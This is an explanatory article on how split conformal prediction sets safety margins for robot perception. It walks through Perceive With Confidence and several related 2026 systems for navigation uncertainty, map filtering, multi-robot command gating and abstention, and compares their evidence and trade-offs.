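Suppose a robot's depth model sometimes overestimates the distance to obstacles. An engineer wants to subtract a fixed margin from every estimate so that, in 95% of cases, the corrected distance is at most the true distance. Split conformal prediction finds this margin in four steps.

1. Collect 99 cases with known true distances that played no part in training the model. (This separation is the "split".)
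2. Give each case a score, here the estimated distance minus the true distance. An estimate of 2.10 m for an obstacle at 2.00 m scores 10 cm, and an estimate that is too short gets a negative score.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the margin. Suppose it is 12 cm.
4. Subtract 12 cm from every new estimate, so that 2.10 m becomes 1.98 m.

The 95% comes from counting. Suppose the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, which means that shuffling the 100 cases would not change their joint probability. Leaving ties aside, its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score, so the margin is large enough with a probability of 95%. For $n$ scores and an allowed failure rate $\epsilon$, the rank to use is

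$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, no score has rank $k$, so no finite margin has the guarantee. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 scores.

The argument requires no assumptions about the model or the shape of its error distribution. A poor model just gets a larger margin. But the 95% is an average over new cases, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose nine cases in ten come from ordinary rooms and one in ten from rooms with glass walls. If the margin is large enough in every ordinary case but in only half of the glass ones, the total is still 95%. This problem occurred in the audit of reconstruction models, where conformal corrections were right overall but wrong for most single scenes.

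The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and the one actually collected may happen to contain few large errors. With 99 scores, about one set in 100 gives a margin that is large enough in fewer than 89% of new cases. Choosing a score of higher rank makes this less likely.

The guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes after calibration. If a warehouse installs glass doors, for example, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the 12 cm margin could fail at any rate. Video causes a similar problem, because ninety-nine consecutive frames of one corridor share most of their errors and so provide little information about the next corridor.

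### One score for each room

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied conformal prediction to a four-legged robot that has to reach a goal in a room full of chairs. In the 2024 paper, an existing network, 3DETR, draws 3D boxes around the obstacles it detects, and the method, PwC, calibrates how much larger the boxes need to be. The journal version appeared online in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in November 2025.

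The calibration cases are whole rooms. Dixit and colleagues simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each and ran the network from 2,000 possible robot positions. The score of room $i$ is the smallest enlargement that works from every position:

$$U_i = \min\{\,q : A_i \subseteq B_{s,i} + \Delta_q \ \text{ for all positions } s\,\}$$

Here $A_i$ is the space the chairs occupy, $B_{s,i}$ is the space inside the boxes predicted from position $s$, and $\Delta_q$ extends each box by $q$ on every side. At each position, only the chairs visible from there count. If the boxes are 10 cm too small from 1,999 positions and 80 cm too small from the remaining one, the room's score is 80 cm.

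Dixit and colleagues wanted a margin that is large enough in 85% of new rooms. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, they chose the rank so that 99% of calibration sets would give a margin that meets this target. By their formula, this means using roughly the 357th smallest of the 400 scores instead of the 341st.

A margin can correct a box that is too small or slightly out of place. It helps much less when the network misses a chair, because only the enlarged box of a neighbouring chair could cover it. A room with a missed chair gets a very large score, and the 85% target can be met only if the number of such rooms is limited.

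### How the planner uses the margin

The robot treats everything inside the enlarged boxes as occupied, the rest of what it can see as free, and everything hidden as unknown. It plans paths only through free space, and a safety filter excludes any state from which a collision would be unavoidable. If the goal is not yet in free space, the robot heads for a point on the edge of the free area and looks again from there. Because the margin changes the map used for planning, the system needs no separate alarm or threshold.

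The first map is very cautious. With the 0.73 m margin that the team used on the real robot, any gap of less than 1.46 m between two chairs is marked as occupied. But the robot keeps a point marked as occupied only if that point lies inside the enlarged boxes from every image so far, so each new view can free more space.

This shrinking is safe only because each score covers a whole room. If the margin is large enough from every position in a room, the chair lies inside the boxes in every image, and so inside their overlap. If the margin were instead large enough in 85% of images, with independent failures, ten images in a row would all be correct about 20% of the time. A single bad image would permanently delete part of a chair from the map.

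Scoring whole rooms also deals with the robot's own motion. An engineer might record images while the robot walks around with the original boxes, and calibrate on those. Once the boxes are larger, however, the robot takes different routes and sees the chairs from different angles, so the recorded images no longer represent what it will see. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. PwC avoids it by demanding a margin that works from all 2,000 positions, whatever route the planner chooses. (Strictly, the guarantee holds for the sampled positions, and a walking robot also takes images between them.)

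In 100 new simulated rooms, a version of PwC that averages errors over positions as well as rooms mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of runs and hit a chair in 14%. PwC itself did neither in any run. When the planner gave more weight to getting close to the goal, misdetections rose to 64% of runs for the averaged version and 2% for PwC. PwC still had no collisions, and the averaged version's collisions fell to 2%, so a less accurate map does not always lead to more collisions.

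### Thirty rooms on a real robot

The hardware test used a Unitree Go1 robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs, none of which had appeared in the calibration. With PwC's margin of 0.73 m, the robot stayed safe in 90% of the trials. With the averaged method's margin of 0.02 m, it classified some occupied space as free in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

The 27 successes in 30 trials are consistent with the guaranteed 85%, but they are weak evidence for the guarantee because they are also compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. The guarantee also did not strictly apply, because the calibration rooms were simulated and had fewer chairs. The comparison between the two margins is more convincing, since both methods were tested on the same 30 arrangements.

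On the real robot, successful runs with the larger margin had paths about as long as those with the averaged method, and Dixit and colleagues report a higher success rate for PwC. In simulation, where the other methods crashed less often, PwC reached the goal slightly less often than they did.

### Three other decision rules

PwC's signal is an error in metres, which a planner can apply directly. Three other systems use different signals. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scores how steadily an agent approaches its goal. *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (Heckman, Biggie and colleagues, 2026) checks a vision-language model's claims before storing them in a map. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) screens a language model's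 proposals before they reach two robots.

| | Signal | Threshold | Action | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darabi and colleagues | Irregular progress towards the goal | 0.35 and 0.65 | Recover, then halt (proposed only) | Failures ranked almost perfectly | Simulation, scored afterwards |
| Heckman and colleagues | Claim conflicts with a second source | Any conflict | Keep the claim out of the map | 1,255 claims refused in 60 seconds | Recorded data |
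| Dwedar and colleagues | Robot could reach an unsafe area | Any overlap | Withhold the command | Motion withheld in 60.2% of cycles | Hardware in a laboratory |

Only the gate changed what a robot did.

### Scoring a whole navigation run

GroundControl starts from the idea that an agent can be confident at every step and still walk in circles. It predicts each new distance to the goal from the previous distance and speed, using a Kalman filter, and treats a large surprise as a sign of trouble. The final score combines this with four other measures:

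$$U = 0.30\,s + 0.25\,f_{\text{prog}} + 0.20\,f_{\text{mono}} + 0.15\,f_{\text{eff}} + 0.10\,f_{\text{osc}}$$

where $s$ is the largest per-step signal, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This signal also includes the filter's own uncertainty and a measure of the agent's indecision. The other terms measure lack of overall progress, steps that fail to reduce the distance, detours and reversed actions.

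Darabi and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o (2024) on 300 episodes and with two other models on the same benchmark. For GPT-4o, the area under the risk-coverage curve averaged 0.20, only 0.0024 above the best possible value. For a score based on how varied the agent's actions were, the area was 0.38.

The ranking is near-perfect partly because $f_{\text{prog}}$ depends on the agent's final distance to the target, which also determines success. An episode succeeds if the agent ends within 1 m of the target. An agent that starts 5 m away and stops at 0.8 m gets 0.16 on this term, and one that stops at 3 m gets 0.60. A score that includes the final distance can rank finished episodes very well without being able to predict failure halfway through. The score also requires the distance to the goal at every step, which a robot searching an unfamiliar house for a mug doesn't know.

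The two thresholds belong to a proposed controller that Darabi and colleagues did not test. It would switch to a recovery behaviour at 0.35 and halt at 0.65. As written, the controller uses the highest per-step signal so far, which can never fall. A robot that crossed the first threshold could therefore never return to its normal plan, even after a successful recovery.

### Refusing claims that conflict with geometry

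The map operator of Heckman and colleagues is designed for robots that combine two sources of labels. A vision-language model names objects, with a confidence of unknown quality. A second channel ties class labels to the measured structure of the scene, and its errors are better known. If the model labels a region as a pedestrian but the second channel labels it as a car, the operator rejects the model's label. If the second channel agrees or gives no label, the operator adds the model's label to the map, weighted by how reliable the model has been for that class.

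Calibrating the weights was not enough, because repeated mistakes by a model can still build up a firm belief from moderate evidence. For example, a claim with a likelihood ratio of 5, at full weight, moves the belief that an object is a car from 0.50 to 0.61, and three such claims move it to 0.70. On KITTI-360, a set of recorded street drives, only 43.9% of the cars in the map were correct with calibration alone, compared with 99.7% when the refusals were added. The 1,255 refusals come from one 60-second stretch of these recordings, and a calibration-only map would have included all of the refused claims.

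The 99.7% figure is too favorable because that test used the dataset's reference labels as both the second channel and the ground truth. A fairer test replaced the second channel with Mask2Former, an ordinary segmentation network, and 98.3% of the cars were still correct. But the network's mistakes caused wrong refusals, which reduced the share of true pedestrians that reached the map from 98% to 82% and the share of traffic signs from 88% to 53%. Refusal also helped far less with pedestrians than with cars. Even with the reference labels, only 21% of the pedestrians in the map were real.

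No robot drove with these maps. A planner would need a rule for places where the operator has refused a claim, since something is probably there even if the label was wrong.

### Confident detections of the nearest people

Dwedar and colleagues worked with a Unitree Go2 robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. A vision-language model describes the Go2's view, software turns the description into obstacles and safe floor, and a language model proposes an action such as "proceed". A separate program then computes every position each robot could reach in the next 1.5 seconds. It approves a command only if those positions avoid all obstacles, stay on safe floor and do not overlap with the other robot's.

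The program first enlarges each obstacle by a radius that adds together allowances for the robot's size, errors in the robot's position, perception errors and delay, plus a final reserve. Based on the measurements, it is a bad idea to set the margin from the detector's confidence, with more room around doubtful objects, although this would be simpler.

| Class | Mean confidence | Mean distance | Closest |
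|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.87 | 0.91 m | 0.51 m |
| Chair | 0.84 | 3.19 m | 0.99 m |
| Cabinet | 0.61 | 1.00 m | 0.64 m |

If the margin were 1 m times (1 − confidence), a person would get 13 cm and a cabinet 39 cm. People were the closest and most critical class, but they would get the smallest margin, because a person less than a metre away is easy to recognise and confidence measures only how sure the detector is of the class. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the probability that an object is a person doesn't determine how close the robot may come to it. In the system's actual rule, the allowance for perception errors depends on both confidence and the error in projecting the object onto the floor.

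Dwedar and colleagues also correlated confidence and distance with the system's risk score. Confidence explained 9.1% of the variation in the score, and distance explained 36.8%. This is weaker evidence than the table because the system calculates the risk score, which is not a record of collisions. Confidence also tended to be higher when risk was higher, so a margin that shrinks with confidence would tend to be smaller when it should be larger.

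The gate's clearest success was at a stairwell, where it approved no forward motion in 361 cycles. Enlarging obstacles would not have helped because there was no object to collide with, so the safe-floor condition alone stopped the robot. That condition relies on the vision-language model to exclude the stairs from the safe floor, and the gate could have approved the motion if the model had included them.

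The paper lists tests that would remove the gate or the camera's input, but it gives no results for them. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the withheld commands would have caused harm, or calculate the gate's abstention precision. The 1,953 cycles also come from only 65 seconds of operation, in which the decision changed 31 times, so they are far from independent trials.

### Slower thinking and withheld labels

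A robot can respond to uncertainty by spending more time on a question, without immediately changing its path. *CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when to do this. While searching for an object such as a bed, the robot uses a small language model to estimate whether a bed is likely to be near the sofa it has just detected. Conformal prediction turns the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a set of plausible answers. For a toilet near a bathtub, the probability of "yes" might be 0.9, so the set contains only that answer and the robot uses it. For a bed near a sofa, it might be 0.6, so the set contains both answers and the same model reasons step by step before answering.

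This happened in 12.4% of queries. In simulated homes, CovNav found the target 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method on two versions of one benchmark, and it also ran on a TurtleBot 4 robot. The uncertainty here is about where people keep their furniture, so if the detector mistakes an armchair for a sofa, the language model can still answer with full confidence about the wrong object.

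*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with abstention. One threshold determines which labels go into the set of plausible answers. A second, which determines when the classifier gives no answer, maximizes the share of warranted abstentions minus the share of needless ones. This choice ignores how harmful a missed failure is compared with a needless abstention, though the cost rule would require that comparison.

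The experiments tested image classifiers on two photograph datasets and a lidar classifier on 3D shapes, with simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur. None used a robot. As conditions worsened, the abstention rate rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. The prediction sets contained the true label more than 90% of the time for camera images, but for lidar this coverage fell as low as about 84.5%, below the 90% target. One would expect this drop if the degraded scans were no longer exchangeable with the calibration data.

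### Do margins make robots timid?

A robot that keeps 73 cm away from everything may make little progress, and its operators may then reduce or disable the margin. Uber's engineers suppressed emergency braking for a similar reason. The reported numbers support this objection to large margins more for some designs than for others.

The most detailed figures for PwC come from simulations in which Dixit and colleagues used some of the 400 rooms to improve the detector and the rest to calibrate the margin.

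| Rooms for training / calibration | Margin | Misdetections | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 200 | 0.64 m | 1% | 0% | 94% |
| 100 / 300 | 0.68 m | 1% | 0% | 89% |
| 300 / 100 | 0.93 m | 2% | 0% | 76% |

The robot never collided, so the 6 to 24% of runs that missed the goal failed because it got stuck or ran out of its 140 seconds. The largest margin, which came from the smallest calibration set, had the most failures. With 100 rooms, guarding against an unlucky calibration set requires using about the 94th smallest score, while with 300 rooms the 270th is enough, which is equivalent to the 90th of 100. More calibration data can therefore let the robot use a smaller margin without weakening the guarantee.

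PwC also depends on the robot being able to look again from another position, as Intervene3D did when it moved its camera to identify a mirror. The hardware test included passages about 1.8 m wide, and the margin left roughly 0.4 m of that width free. In one of the published examples, the robot got through a narrow path. A fixed margin that never shrank would restrict the robot much more.

The multi-robot gate seems more conservative. It withheld motion in 43.6% of cycles in an office with no moving obstacle, a test meant to show normal operation, although the system rated its state as safe in 92.2% of them. The average forward speed over all four scenarios was 9 cm per second. Dwedar and colleagues give no success rate for reaching the goal, so it isn't clear how much this caution hurt performance. They expect the gate to approve motion even less often in more crowded scenes.

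CovNav avoids most of the problem because it simply delays its answer when it is uncertain, which happens only about one time in eight. A system that abstains 63.4% of the time, as in the simulated bad weather, would need a fallback that can operate for most of a journey. A car that could only stop when it abstained would hardly move in heavy fog. Stopping may well be right, but the owner would have to plan for it.

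PwC's good results also depend on a modest target. An 85% guarantee permits a misdetection in 15 out of 100 rooms, which is more than most warehouse operators would accept, even if many misdetections cause no collision. A 99.9% target would need at least 999 calibration rooms. With exactly 999, the margin would be the largest score among them, so one room with a badly missed chair could set the margin for every other room.

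Dixit and colleagues suggest including the network's own confidence in the score, so that the margin would be large only where the network is unsure. If that confidence were a poor predictor of which errors are larger, the average guarantee would still hold in exchangeable rooms, but the robot would leave large margins around the wrong chairs.
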